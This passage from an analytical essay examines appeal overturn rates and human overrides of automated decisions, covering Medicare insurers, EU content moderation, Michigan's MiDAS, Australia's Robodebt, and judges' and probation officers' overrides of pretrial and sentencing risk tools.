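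The insurers differ a great deal. Members of Kaiser's plans appealed 1.6% of denials and won 51.0% of those appeals, so appeals changed less than 1% of Kaiser's denials. Centene reversed 95.5% of appealed denials. Its reviewers may have been generous, but its first decisions may also have been worse, since it had the second-highest denial rate.

The problem with relying on overturn rates is even clearer in traditional Medicare, which the government runs directly and which requires prior authorization for far fewer services. In 2022, 63.9% of appeals over certain medical equipment succeeded, compared with 26.3% of appeals over non-emergency ambulance transport. But people appealed only 1.5% of equipment denials, while they appealed 19.6% of ambulance denials. Appeals therefore reversed about 1% of the equipment denials and 5% of the ambulance denials.

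None of these numbers is specific to automated decisions. KFF notes that insurers use artificial intelligence to review requests, but the federal data don't break denials down by type of service or separate those made by software from those made by a nurse or doctor. The 80.7% overturn rate therefore can't serve as an error rate for insurers' algorithms. The government is running a pilot this year to collect more detail, and in January 2026 it began testing AI-assisted prior authorization in traditional Medicare in six states.

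A low overturn rate also doesn't prove that the first decisions were good. About three-quarters of appeals in US courts fail, according to *On the Design of the Appeals Process* (Shavell, 2010). We can't infer from this that trial judges make far fewer mistakes than insurers, because different people bring the two kinds of appeal, at different costs, and the reviewers apply different standards.

### Content moderation in the European Union

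The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, has produced appeals on a much larger scale. According to heise online's *50 million times right*, platforms must explain each moderation decision and offer an internal review. A high share of people should therefore learn of a decision and of their right to appeal it. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that users appealed 165 million decisions through these internal systems and platforms reversed 30% of them, or almost 50 million.

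Fifty million corrections is a large benefit, and opt-outs could hardly have delivered it, since no platform could have humans judge every post from the start. The Commission presents the figure as a success for users, but it also counts decisions that the platforms themselves withdrew. The announcement doesn't give the number of decisions that users left unchallenged. Without it, one can't work out what share of users appealed, let alone the correction rate.

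The Commission's totals also combine automated decisions with those of human moderators, so an overturn rate of 30% might hide a higher rate for software than for people, or the reverse. The Commission does report that platforms took 99% of their moderation decisions in the first half of 2025 to enforce their own terms and conditions. A platform's reviewer can therefore catch a post that the system misread, but will normally not change a bad rule.

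Organisations that hear appeals do not always welcome more of them. In *DSA appeals*, a blog analysis of platforms' own reports for the second half of 2025, Maynard finds that platforms overturned about four in ten of the decisions users contested. Maynard also finds that they suspended far more people for filing junk appeals than for filing junk reports about other users' content. Such suspensions work rather like Shavell's fee. They may deter people with hopeless cases, or people with good cases who can't be sure the platform will agree.

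Users who lose can go to an independent body. The European Commission says these bodies reviewed over 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok in the first half of 2025 and overturned the platforms' decisions in 52% of the closed cases. One of them, Appeals Centre Europe in Dublin, received more than 24,000 complaints between April 2025 and March 2026, Courthouse News reports, far fewer than the tens of millions of internal appeals that platforms reject. Unlike a tenant's appeal, a complaint to the centre can also argue that the decision was too lenient, because the platform wrongly left something up.

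Independence doesn't help much when the reviewer lacks the evidence. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report May 2026* (2026) states that in the vast majority of disputes over suspended accounts, platforms were "unable or unwilling" to supply the content that the centre needed to judge the suspension. Suspension is among the harshest penalties a platform can impose, yet it is the decision the centre is least able to check. When the centre could judge a case, it often disagreed with the platform, including about 65% of the time when the platform had removed a post under its rules on restricted goods and services.

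### Michigan's fraud findings

The number of unappealed errors is unknown for Medicare and the platforms. Michigan is an exception because the state later reviewed its own decisions. From 1 October 2013 to 7 August 2015, its Unemployment Insurance Agency let a computer system, MiDAS, accuse people of benefit fraud without human review. Some of the claims dated back to 2007, Government Technology reports, and some of the accused faced criminal charges. The system flagged 53,633 cases, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016).

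Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017) reports that the state re-examined 22,427 fraud findings made by computer and decided that 20,965 of them were not fraud, an error rate of 93%. About 28,000 other findings had involved some human work. Partway through the review of those, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) announced that the agency had reversed about 47.5% of the cases it had reviewed that year. The human involvement may have helped, though the two sets of cases probably differed in other ways too, and an error rate of nearly half is still high.

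Michigan's state auditor found that fraud findings survived only 8% of appeals, according to Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017). The overturn rate of about 92% was almost the same as the error rate that the state found among the automated cases. In the rental example, the overturn rate was five times the true error rate because the wronged applicants were much more likely to appeal. In Michigan, the system had wronged nearly everyone it accused, so self-selection barely distorted the overturn rate. Nobody could have known that from the 92% alone, but it was surely reason enough to check a sample of the cases that were not appealed.

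Many of the accused never reached a judge. The auditor also found that in 2014 the agency failed to give people proper notice of the accusations, which left them unable to appeal in time. Others would have had to pay for help. Michigan Public (2015) reports that a man named Patterson spent $2,000 he had set aside for taxes on a lawyer. The judge found no evidence of fraud and ruled for him. Patterson knew he had been honest, which satisfies Shavell's knowledge condition, but an equally honest person without $2,000 to spend might well have let the finding stand.

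The successful appeals did not fix the system either. Government Technology reports that the administrative judges who heard these appeals referred to a problem with the system's data in many of their decisions. MiDAS still kept issuing findings until August 2015, when the agency began requiring employees to review and issue them. The large review came after federal officials, including the Michigan congressman Sander Levin, raised concerns, according to a Guardian story in the AI Incident Database. Lawyers were also suing the state in federal court at the time. The state eventually announced refunds of $20.8 million, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Unemployment agency to issue $20.8M refunds for false jobless fraud*, but they came too late for families who had already lost homes or gone bankrupt.

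### Winning an appeal without changing the system

The correction rate treats each error separately. When one faulty rule produces all the errors, a single successful appeal could fix thousands of them if the organisation accepts the ruling and changes the rule. The Australian government did not do this in its Robodebt scheme.

Robodebt averaged people's annual income from tax records across the year and compared the result with the fortnightly earnings they had reported while on benefits. For example, a woman might earn $26,000 in the first half of the year, then lose her job and claim benefits. She correctly reports earning nothing in each fortnight of the second half. The averaging spreads her wages over all 26 fortnights, so she appears to have earned $1,000 in each fortnight on benefits and hidden it. The system then issued debt notices automatically. The government wrongly recovered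 more than $750 million from 381,000 people, according to The New Daily (2023).

People who disputed a debt had to go through an internal review before they could reach the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, an independent body, and the review itself filtered out some cases. The Administrative Review Council's *Social security inquiry Issues Paper* summarises evidence that officials gave people insufficient reasons for decisions and conflicting information about their rights. Officials also refused some people a formal review or steered them into a less formal reassessment. Some applicants found the process intimidating and harrowing.

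The tribunal sided with the person in 79% of its rulings on debts based on averaging. The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* reports that the tribunal declined to accept such debts in 431 cases and accepted them in 114, according to the royal commission that later investigated the scheme. But those 545 rulings amount to only about one for every 700 people who wrongly paid. The commission also found that in the 114 rulings in the government's favour, the tribunal had not considered the legal principles that might have made averaging unlawful.

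Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal, ruled in March 2017 that the averaging method was unlawful, and he ruled the same way in four more cases that year. The department didn't appeal. An appeal would have taken the cases to the tribunal's second tier and made them public. The tribunal held first-tier hearings in private and did not publish the decisions, so other people with the same kind of debt had no way to learn about his rulings. The department, in the commission's words, "felt free to reject the reasoning in those decisions" and kept averaging.

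Shavell's model of incentives helps to explain why this was possible. When the department lost an appeal, it gave up one debt, but accepting the ruling would have meant giving up the whole scheme. The department was therefore better off losing appeals as long as few people appealed and nobody could read the results.

A more mundane part of the failure was that the manager of the department's own appeals branch had not read the key 2017 ruling, as she told the commission. The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023) quotes her explanation that a branch of 400 people could not read all 13,000 decisions the tribunal made each year. That is believable, but it also shows how an organisation can handle a large number of appeals without learning anything from them.

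Carney left the tribunal in September 2017, when the government did not renew his position, and in 2018 he published his criticism in a journal. His article and another tribunal ruling prompted officials to seek outside legal advice, and a draft of that advice in August concluded that the averaging was not permitted. Officials neither had the draft finalised nor acted on it. In 2019 Madeleine Masterton, who had received one of the debts, skipped the complaints process and sued in the Federal Court. She later told the commission that she wanted to prove on a larger scale that the scheme was unlawful. Her case led to the end of averaging that November, more than two and a half years after Carney's first ruling.

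The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) found that the tribunal and the other oversight bodies had been ineffective "in presenting any hindrance to the Scheme's continuance" (quoted in APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission Overview of Final Report*, 2024). The commission's recommendations included a clear path to review of automated decisions, a system for bringing significant rulings to senior officials, and publication of first-tier rulings that matter for law or policy. The tribunal that replaced the old one in October 2024 must now publish decisions that involve a significant conclusion of law or have significant implications for policy.

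The Administrative Review Council says that Services Australia, which now pays these benefits, publishes no figures on how many people ask for an internal review, the step before the tribunal, or how many succeed. The tribunal's figures are public. It changed 26% of the social security payment decisions brought to it in 2022–23 and 49% in 2023–24, when it dealt with a number of cases about another unlawful way of calculating income.

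## How often are criminal justice risk tools overridden, and in which direction?

Appeal statistics cover only the people who complain, so we can learn little from them about how a reviewer would treat everyone else. Records from criminal courts are more complete because researchers can count how often judges and officers override a risk tool across all its cases. Judges override the tools often, and probation officers less often. In most of the places researchers have studied, most overrides are upward.

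### What overrides can reveal about appeals

A judge in concurrent review sees every case, including the many that the tool got right. If people with good grounds are more likely to appeal, as Shavell's theory predicts, a reviewer of appeals should find more errors per hundred cases than a bail judge does. In that respect, override rates understate how often appeals should succeed.

Timing and information, however, probably make later reviewers less likely than bail judges to override a tool. A bail judge can reject a recommendation before anyone acts on it, whereas a reviewer on appeal has to reverse a decision that the organisation has already acted on. The judge also sees the defendant and can hear from both lawyers, although *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025) puts the length of these hearings at two to five minutes. A reviewer at a lender or a letting agency may have only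 the file that the software used, plus whatever the person sends in.

The direction of an override matters more than any of this. A tenant's appeal can only help the tenant, so its nearest equivalent is a downward override. If judges overrode 40% of a tool's recommendations, nearly always upward, that would show they are willing to disagree with the tool, but it would be poor evidence that they would overturn recommendations that are too harsh.

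### Judges who are harsher than the tool

When New York City judges override the city's pretrial risk tool, they are mostly stricter than it recommends. *Alignment with New York City's Pretrial Release Assessment* (Goh, Rempel and Weill, 2025) examined 251,917 arraignments (first court appearances) from 2021 to 2023. The tool recommended release on recognizance for 88% of defendants, including 79% of those charged with a violent felony and 77% of those charged with a nonviolent one. Judges followed that recommendation in 83% of misdemeanour cases, 51% of nonviolent felony cases and 30% of violent felony cases. They set bail or ordered detention in 41% of those violent felony cases and released the person under supervision in the other 29%.

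When the tool recommended against release on recognizance, judges agreed in 96% of violent felony cases, 89% of nonviolent felony cases and 75% of misdemeanour cases. This recommendation is easy to follow because any decision stricter than release on a promise to return to court counts as agreement.

Upward overrides outnumbered downward ones by more than ten to one. The tool recommended release on recognizance for 88% of defendants, but judges granted it to 63%, so at least 25 in every hundred defendants got a stricter result than the tool recommended. The tool recommended against release on recognizance for only 9 in every hundred. Even if judges had overridden a quarter of those recommendations, which was the rate for misdemeanours, there would have been about two downward overrides per hundred defendants.

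Judges released on recognizance only 39% of people charged with a violent felony who had even the maximum score of 25 points, and 17% of those with 19 to 22 points. Within violent felony cases, judges followed 48% of release recommendations when the charge was assault but 11% when it involved firearms.

New York law makes this pattern hard to justify. Judges are supposed to impose only what is needed to bring the person back to court, and may not detain someone for being dangerous. Goh and colleagues point out that people charged with violent felonies are, if anything, more likely than others to return. The tool is also already stricter with them, because some scores between 12 and 18 lead to a recommendation of release on a misdemeanour charge but not on a violent felony charge. But the statute also requires judges to consider other factors, and amendments in 2022 added a history of using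 or possessing guns and whether the alleged crime caused serious harm, so a judge who sets bail in a shooting case may be following the statute.

The overrides also introduced a racial gap that was not in the recommendations. In violent felony cases, the tool recommended release on recognizance for 78% of Black and Hispanic defendants and 77% of white defendants. Judges followed those recommendations for 43% of the white defendants, 32% of the Hispanic defendants and 26% of the Black defendants. The gap between Black and white defendants shrank from 17 percentage points to 9 once Goh and colleagues controlled for charges, criminal history, housing and other factors.

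Goh and colleagues think much of the gap arises because judges give too much weight to facts that the tool has already counted. For example, the tool may count a missed court date from two years ago against a defendant, and the judge may then see it on the record and count it again. The researchers do not treat the remaining 9 points as proof of overt bias, since judges may rely on other traits that correlate with race and that they wrongly believe predict missing court.

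How often judges override a risk tool varies widely from judge to judge. In *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment*, Anwar, Engberg and colleagues (2024) found that 15% of judges followed release recommendations less than 40% of the time, while 22% followed them more than 70% of the time. The judge's area, age and previous occupation helped to predict the rate, but half of the variation could not be explained by anything the researchers could observe about the judge. When judges departed from the tool, it was often because they penalised criminal history and the grade of the charge more heavily than it did.

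The judges who followed the tool most released more than three times as many defendants as those who followed it least. Defendants assigned to the two groups reoffended at the same rate, and racial disparities in detention were smaller among judges who followed the tool more. The reoffending comparison covers all defendants assigned to a judge, not only those released, which helps with the selective labels problem. If the stricter judges' extra detentions had prevented much crime, their defendants as a group should have reoffended less. This inference assumes that the two groups of judges received similar defendants.

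### Kentucky's attempt to change the default

To make judges more lenient, Kentucky passed a law that, from June 2011, required them to consider a risk assessment and made release without money bail the default for low- and moderate-risk defendants. According to *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025), 90% of cases fell into those two categories, but judges had previously waived money bail in only 32% of cases. Judges could easily override the default by giving a pretrial officer a reason of a few words over the phone, such as "flight risk".

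Stevenson and Doleac (2018) calculate that if all the judges had followed the default of waiving money bail for low- and moderate-risk defendants, the share of these defendants released before trial would have risen by 37 percentage points. It actually rose by four points, from 63% to 67%, and within a couple of years it had fallen below its starting level. The median judge waived money bail for only 37% of these defendants, overruling the default about two-thirds of the time. Some judges waived it for more than 70%, while others almost never did.

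Release without bail initially rose by more than release overall. The Intercept (2020) reports an increase of 13 percentage points, more than half of which had disappeared by the beginning of 2016. Overall release presumably rose less because many of the people who no longer had to post bail would have paid it and been released anyway.

Kentucky's judges overrode the tool in most cases, but it still influenced their decisions. Albright compared low- and moderate-risk cases, which received the new recommendation, with high-risk cases, which did not. Judges could already see the risk levels before the law, and she estimated that they had used them in about 80% of cases. After accounting for the cases in which they had not, she found that the recommendation itself raised the rate of lenient bail decisions by 30–40% in cases near the cut-off.

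Virginia had a similar experience with a sentencing tool it adopted in 2002 to identify nonviolent offenders who could safely avoid prison or jail, or at least serve less time. Stevenson and Doleac report that the median judge diverted only about 40% of the people the tool recommended, and that the diversion rate among eligible offenders fell from 34% to 33%.

### Judges who are more lenient

A large county in the south-eastern United States shows the opposite pattern. *Examining Adherence to the Public Safety Assessment and Release Conditions Matrix* (Bechtel, Grodensky and colleagues, 2024) covers 8,486 people booked into the county's jail in 2017 and 2018. Pretrial services officers, who interview and assess defendants for the court, recommended detention for 78% of them. Judges departed from the officers' recommendations in 47% of cases. They overrode 55% of the recommendations to detain,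 releasing 3,635 people, and 19% of the recommendations to release, detaining 352.

But the judges were overriding the officers' recommendations, not the tool's. The county used the Public Safety Assessment, whose matrix recommends conditions of release but never detention. The officers added the detention recommendations themselves, although about three-quarters of the defendants scored in the lower half of the scale for missing court. Bechtel and colleagues suggest that the judges were tempering overly cautious advice. When the judges released someone, they may have come closer to the tool's recommendation than the officers had.

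Judges in a mid-Atlantic city also rejected many harsh recommendations. NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024) reports that they overrode 54% of recommendations to detain and 12% of recommendations to release between October 2016 and March 2020. These two places offer the most encouraging evidence for appeals, because officials there rejected harsh advice on a large scale. But those officials were judges, who work for neither the tool's maker nor the agency that made the recommendation, and no detention had taken effect when they decided.

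### Probation officers

Probation officers use risk tools to decide how closely to supervise someone after a conviction. They override the tools less often than judges do, but their overrides go even more heavily in one direction. In *Risk Assessment Overrides*, Cohen, Lowenkamp and colleagues (2020) examined 259,571 people under US federal supervision whom officers first assessed between August 2012 and July 2017. The tool uses fifteen predictors to score each person from 0 to 18 and assigns one of four risk levels. Officers changed the assigned level for 10.6% of these people, nearly always to a higher one.

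About half of the overrides were discretionary, meaning that an officer thought the score was wrong for that person. The others followed policies that allow overrides for people convicted of sex offences, people who are persistently violent or severely mentally ill, and young people with long records. The sex offence policy produced 45% of all overrides. Only 3.1% of the people under supervision had a current sex offence, compared with 26.3% of those whose scores officers overrode, which implies that officers overrode the scores of about nine in ten people with a current sex offence.

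Similar patterns appear with the Level of Service tools, a widely used family of assessments that Cohen and colleagues also review. In a large Canadian study by Wormith and colleagues (2012), officers overrode the score for 35.1% of people convicted of sex crimes and 15.1% of everyone else. They raised the risk level for 14.9% of the whole sample and lowered it for 1.6%. For the youth version, Schmidt and colleagues (2016) found override rates of 74% for young people with sex offences and 41.6% for the others. Every override in that study raised the risk level.

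Guay and Parent (2018) is the one exception among these studies. Of 3,646 Canadians on probation or released from custody, only 237 (6.5%) had their risk level overridden, with 144 lowered and 93 raised. So probation staff can use their discretion leniently with much the same tool, although they lowered the risk level for only about 4% of the people they assessed.

### The rates side by side

The percentages in the table differ in what they measure. Some cover every recommendation, others only recommendations to release, and the Kentucky and Virginia figures describe the median judge. The table also includes a randomised trial in Wisconsin, where judges followed the tool about 70% of the time, and Harris County, Texas, where a federal judge found frequent departures from pretrial services' recommendations, according to *Judging Risk*.

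| Place | Years | Decision | Share overridden | Direction | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York City | 2021–2023 | Release before trial | Recommendations to release: 70% for violent felonies, 49% for nonviolent felonies, 17% for misdemeanours. Recommendations against: 4%, 11% and 25% | Mostly upward | Goh and colleagues |
| United States, comparison of judges | Published 2024 | Release before trial | 15% of judges override more than 60% of recommendations to release; 22% override fewer than 30% | Upward; covers only recommendations to release | Anwar and colleagues |
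| Kentucky | After June 2011 | Money bail | About two-thirds of recommendations for release without bail (median judge) | Upward; covers only recommendations to release | Stevenson and Doleac |
| Harris County, Texas | Before the federal bail order | Bail | Up to 66% of release recommendations | Not broken down | *Judging Risk* |
| South-eastern US county | 2017–2018 | Release before trial | 47% overall: 55% of recommendations to detain, 19% of recommendations to release | 91% downward | Bechtel and colleagues |
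| Mid-Atlantic US city | 2016–2020 | Release before trial | 54% of recommendations to detain, 12% of recommendations to release | Both; higher rate downward | NBER |
| Wisconsin trial | Published 2023–2025 | Bail | About 30% | Not broken down | Dyevre and Shahvaroughi |
| Virginia | After 2002 | Diversion from prison or jail | About 60% of recommendations to divert (median judge) | Upward; covers only recommendations to divert | Stevenson and Doleac |
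| US federal supervision | 2012–2017 | Level of supervision | 10.6% | Nearly all upward | Cohen and colleagues |
| Canada, adults | Published 2012 | Risk level | 35.1% for sex crimes, 15.1% for others | About 90% upward | Cohen and colleagues |
| Canada, adults | Published 2018 | Risk level | 6.5% | 61% downward | Cohen and colleagues |
| Canada, young people | Published 2016 | Risk level | 74% for sex offences, 41.6% for others | All upward | Cohen and colleagues |
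| Ohio, young people | Published 2015 | Risk level | 7% | Not broken down | Cohen and colleagues |

### Why the direction varies

Blame explains a good deal of it, because wrongful releases come to light and wrongful detentions don't. Albright turns this into a simple model. Let *P*m be the chance of misconduct if the judge doesn't require money bail, and *C*m what the resulting blame costs the judge. Let *P*d be the chance that bail keeps the defendant in jail, and *C*d what a detention costs the judge. The judge requires bail if

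*P*d × *C*d < *P*m × *C*m

Suppose a defendant has a 10% chance of misconduct and a 50% chance of being unable to pay bail. If the judge counts a detention as a loss of 1 and the blame for a bad release as a loss of 20, bail has an expected loss of 0.5 and release has an expected loss of 2, so the judge requires bail. Release becomes the better choice only when the blame counts for less than five times as much as a detention. A recommendation to release can reduce the blame, because the judge can later point out that the state advised it. Albright's results fit this account. The judges she studied already had the risk levels, so a recommendation that only conveyed information should not have changed their decisions.

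Elections probably make judges' fear of blame worse. Stevenson and Doleac note that Kentucky elects its circuit judges. They contrast it with New Jersey, where pro-reform governors appointed the judges and jail populations fell steeply after a bail reform that included a risk tool. The comparison is suggestive at best, because it covers only two states and they differ in many other ways.

Unelected pretrial officers also worry about blame. For *Overriding (In)justice*, Riley (2024) interviewed 74 people who work in or around pretrial services, most of them in Virginia. One officer said that on a rape charge he would recommend no bond whatever the tool advised, so that a later crime could not "come back on me." He added, "I am overriding a computer, let the judge override me." If many officers think this way, some of the downward overrides that researchers attribute to lenient judges will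 only reverse an officer's earlier upward override.

The mix of recommendations better explains why judges in the south-eastern county released thousands of people against advice, which fear of blame can't explain. New York's judges released 63% of defendants on recognizance, and the south-eastern judges released a similar share, 61%, though the New York figure leaves out people released with conditions. New York's judges look harsh because their tool had recommended release on recognizance for 88% of defendants, while the south-eastern judges look lenient because officers there had recommended release for only 22%. Judges who release about six defendants in ten will override the first set of recommendations mostly upward and the second mostly downward.

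Probation policies for whole classes of offence also lead to more upward overrides. When officers raise the risk level of nearly everyone with a sex offence, they are applying a rule, so the number of these overrides is a poor measure of how carefully they examine individuals. Such a rule would probably also work against the person in an appeal, because a reviewer who shares the organisation's view of sex offences has no reason to restore the lower score.

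How often judges follow a tool also depends on local habits. For nonviolent felonies, judges in the Bronx followed 72% of the recommendations to release on recognizance, while judges in Manhattan, using the same tool under the same law, followed about 39%. In Queens, the rate for violent felonies fell from 38% to 27% in two years. *Ghosting the Machine* (Pruss, 2023) found that Pennsylvania's judges overwhelmingly ignore the state's sentencing tool, and attributes this partly to county norms about presentence reports. General distrust of algorithms doesn't seem to be the cause, since even strong supporters of risk assessment criticised this tool.

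### Why the override rate can't show whether review works

The override rate depends heavily on the tool's cut-off score. Kentucky recommended release without money bail for everyone who scored below 14 on a 24-point scale. Albright calculates that a cut-off of 4 would have matched the share of defendants for whom judges were already waiving bail. With that cut-off, judges could have kept making the same decisions and appeared to agree with the tool far more often.

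Researchers also can't usually tell whether an official considered the recommendation. In a survey that Bechtel and colleagues cite, 80% of judges reported that the Public Safety Assessment "always" or "often" informed their decisions, but court records don't show whether it did in a given case. Goh and colleagues warn that New York's judges may have applied their own standards, which happened to match the tool's for misdemeanours but not for felonies. For nonviolent felonies, the judges followed 51% of recommendations to release, about the share they would have followed by tossing a coin. That figure alone can't rule out random decisions, but the judges followed the recommendation for 71% of people with a perfect score and 37% of those with 19 or 20 points, so they weren't deciding at random.

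Some overrides never enter the record. Virginia tells its pretrial officers not to override more than 15% of recommendations, but Riley found that they have ways around the limit. They can describe aggravating or mitigating circumstances to the court without formally overriding the recommendation. They can also change the inputs. One officer described altering the answers on employment and drug history in borderline cases to see whether the recommendation would change, and sometimes keeping the new answers. Two officers in the same agency disagreed about whether a person needed to work 20 or 30 hours a week to count as employed. An office could report a very low override rate while its staff changed many outcomes.

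Even an accurate count of overrides doesn't measure whether they were right. Suppose two judges each override 20 of 100 recommendations to release. The first detains 20 people who would have fled, and the second detains 20 who would have come to every hearing. Their override rates are identical, and the only way to tell whose decisions were better is to find out, or estimate, what the detained defendants would have done if released.

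## Do overrides correct errors or add them?

In the most detailed study of overrides, set in a mid-Atlantic American city, most judges made a bail tool's decisions worse by overriding it, and about one in ten made them better. A randomised trial in Wisconsin seems to conflict with this finding, because the tool would have imposed more unnecessary cash bail than the judge did. How the researchers dealt with people whom judges did not release helps reconcile the two results.

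### The missing outcomes

Judges in New York and Kentucky most often override upward, and these overrides are the hardest to check because of the selective labels problem.

Judging the tool only by the people who were released gives the wrong answer. Suppose 200 people get the same low score and judges release the 150 who seem most dependable. If the judges are at all good at this, those 150 will behave better than the other 50 would have. An estimate based on the 150 would therefore credit the tool with the judges' skill.

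Guessing the missing outcomes doesn't work either. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang tried it with the data from the mid-Atlantic city in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023). They assumed first that none of the detained defendants would have offended or missed court if released, and then that all of them would have. Between these extremes, the share of judges who did worse than the tool could be anything from 0% to 98%.

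### How to compare a judge with a tool

Angelova and her co-authors got a much narrower answer by using the way the court assigned its judges. About sixty judges covered the bail court in rotating day and night shifts, so the judge a defendant faced depended mainly on the time of arrest. Judges who worked the same kinds of shift in the same period saw similar defendants.

Some of these judges released nearly everyone with a low score, so their cases show how low-scoring people behave when released. Because cases were assigned to judges almost at random, the low-scoring people whom stricter judges detained would probably have behaved in much the same way. Where no judge released everyone below a given score, the researchers plotted each judge's rate of misconduct (a missed court date or a new arrest) against the judge's release rate, drew a line through the points and extended it to a release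 rate of 100%. They repeated this for a range of cut-off scores to estimate how much misconduct there would be if the tool alone chose whom to release.

They then compared each judge with the tool at the judge's own release rate:

Δ = *M*judge − *M*tool

*M*judge is the share of the people the judge released who then committed misconduct. *M*tool is the estimated share if the court had released the same number of people, starting with those who had the lowest risk scores. A positive Δ means that the judge's choices led to a higher rate of misconduct than release by risk score would have.

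Take three imaginary judges who each see 100 similar defendants.

| | People released | Misconduct among them | Misconduct if the tool had chosen the same number | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 80 | 12 (15%) | 12 (15%) | 0 |
| Judge B | 60 | 9 (15%) | 6 (10%) | +5 points |
| Judge C | 80 | 10 (12.5%) | 12 (15%) | −2.5 points |

Suppose the tool's official cut-off recommends release for 70 of the 100. Judge A is more lenient, so she overrides the tool ten times, releasing the next ten people in its ranking. These overrides don't count as mistakes under the method, because she differs from the tool only in how much risk she accepts.

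Judge B has the same misconduct rate as Judge A but detained twice as many people. If the tool had also detained 40 people, there would have been six cases of misconduct instead of nine. Judge B's three extra wrongful releases also mean three extra wrongful detentions, because he detained three harmless people in place of the three he wrongly released. Judge C makes fewer wrongful releases and fewer wrongful detentions than the tool.

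### Most judges did worse

Angelova and colleagues applied this method to 37,855 cases decided by 62 judges. They estimate that 90% of the judges had a higher misconduct rate among the defendants they released than the tool would have had at the same release rate, while 10% had a lower one. On average, the judges' discretion raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. The researchers also estimate that letting the tool decide at the existing release rates would have prevented about 300 offences and missed court dates a year.

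These figures come from the 2023 working paper. Angelova and colleagues report the same 90% and 10% in the version the *Review of Economic Studies* published in 2025.

More surprisingly, an estimated 69% of judges did worse than if they had released the same number of people at random. This estimate is much less certain than the 90%, with a standard error of 14 percentage points rather than 6. But the averages point the same way. Among the defendants whom judges released, 15.9% committed misconduct, and the researchers estimate that the rate would have been 14.7% if the judges had released everybody. Since judges released 83% of defendants, these numbers imply that only about 9% of the people they detained would have committed misconduct, so the judges seem to have detained people who were safer on average than those they released. The 9% is very rough, because an error of one point in the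 14.7% would change it by about six points.

Releasing everyone would have lowered the misconduct rate among released people, but with more people out of jail, total misconduct would have risen from about 13 incidents per hundred defendants to nearly 15.

The most relevant decisions for appeals are downward overrides, in which judges release people against the tool's advice. These people were 14.8 percentage points more likely to commit misconduct than people whom both the judge and the tool wanted to release. Combined with the override rates, this implies that roughly 29% of those released against the tool's advice committed misconduct. They were riskier, as the tool predicted, but about seven in ten came to court and were not rearrested. Whether the judges were right to release them depends on how much risk one thinks is acceptable.

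The tool in this study was a simple points system that the city had developed and tested on its own defendants. When the researchers replaced it with a machine-learning model, misconduct fell by another 0.4 points on average, and the share of judges who did worse rose to 95%.

### What the better judges did differently

The better judges overrode the tool about as often as the others. They also didn't differ detectably in experience, sex, race, party or legal training. Only a career in law enforcement predicted performance, with former police officers about 25 percentage points less likely to be among the better judges. The researchers suggest that police work may train people to decide fast, without considering the alternatives, but they have no direct evidence for this.

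Luck doesn't explain the difference between judges. Angelova and colleagues split each judge's cases into an earlier and a later half and found a correlation of 0.64 between performance in the two, after allowing for statistical noise. But the estimates were too imprecise to show reliably how well any one judge performed. The researchers' "high-skill" group includes every judge whose estimated probability of doing worse than the tool was below 90%, so some of its members may well have done worse than the tool.

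Both groups treated the facts in the tool's formula almost the same way but differed in how they used other information. The judges had a report that listed the defendant's address, phone number, race and detailed charges, and any concerns a pretrial officer had noted. The weaker judges were less likely than the better ones to release people who had no phone number or lived out of state, though neither fact predicted misconduct particularly well. They were more likely to release people with aggravating factors, such as a perceived threat to others, which did predict misconduct.

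The weaker judges set money bail about 10 percentage points more often for defendants with the same score, and their decisions were especially poor when they set it. To use money bail well, a judge has to know what the defendant can afford, and the report didn't include that. The better judges more often ordered supervision or drug and alcohol conditions. In a survey of 28 of the judges, the better ones put more weight on mental health, addiction and money, and less on race.

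The weaker judges also overreacted to individual cases. After they handled the case of someone arrested for a serious violent crime while on pretrial release, their release rate fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts. The better judges' rate barely changed after such cases. Usually a different judge had released the person, so the case was of little use in assessing the next defendant. Across all judges, the drop was 10 points for non-white defendants and less than one point for white defendants. Release rates were back to normal by the fourth shift.

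The judges worked in conditions quite like those of a paper appeal. They generally made up their minds from the report before the hearing, which was held by video and usually lasted less than five minutes. They typically asked the defendant no questions, and the prosecutor was almost never there. A reviewer who rereads a file at a bank or a letting agency would have much the same kind of information, and could also be misled by an irrelevant detail.

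### Were the judges pursuing other aims?

A judge who knowingly accepts more risk to achieve something else hasn't made a prediction error. She might care far more about violence than about missed court dates, or want to spare a parent from losing a job. Rating her decisions by defendants' misconduct would then give her a worse score for a choice she was entitled to make.

This objection has less force for bail than for most decisions, because the law in this city allowed judges to consider only the risk of misconduct. Angelova and colleagues still tested it by repeating the analysis with missed court dates alone, new arrests alone and new violent arrests alone, and the results were similar each time. When they weighted each kind of misconduct by its estimated cost to society, 91% of judges did worse than the tool. They also split the comparison by defendants' race, age and education and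 by the severity of the charge, and at least 74% of judges did worse in every group.

The less accurate judges don't seem to have been giving up accuracy for racial fairness, which might have been another hidden aim. About a third of the judges produced smaller gaps than the tool did between white and non-white defendants who posed the same risk, but these tended to be the more accurate judges.

These checks can't rule out every motive. They would miss a judge who makes exceptions for people caring for a sick relative, for instance. But such exceptions would have to be very common to explain why most judges did no better than a random draw.

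In sentencing, the objection is much stronger, because judges may lawfully consider punishment, blame and rehabilitation as well as risk. Stevenson and Doleac found that judges in Virginia were lenient toward young defendants even though the sentencing tool rated them as likely to reoffend. Youth raises a risk score, but courts have long treated it as a reason for mercy, since young people seem less to blame for what they do. These overrides look like mistakes if one measures them by reoffending alone, but many look like corrections if one thinks that a nineteen-year-old deserves a second chance, which a tool built to predict reoffending doesn't consider.

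Probation officers' overrides are harder to justify, because a supervision level is supposed to reflect risk. Cohen and colleagues found that the federal officers' overrides, which were mostly upward, did not improve prediction. One possible reason is that a policy of raising the level for nearly everyone convicted of a sex offence adds no information about which of them will reoffend.

### The Wisconsin trial

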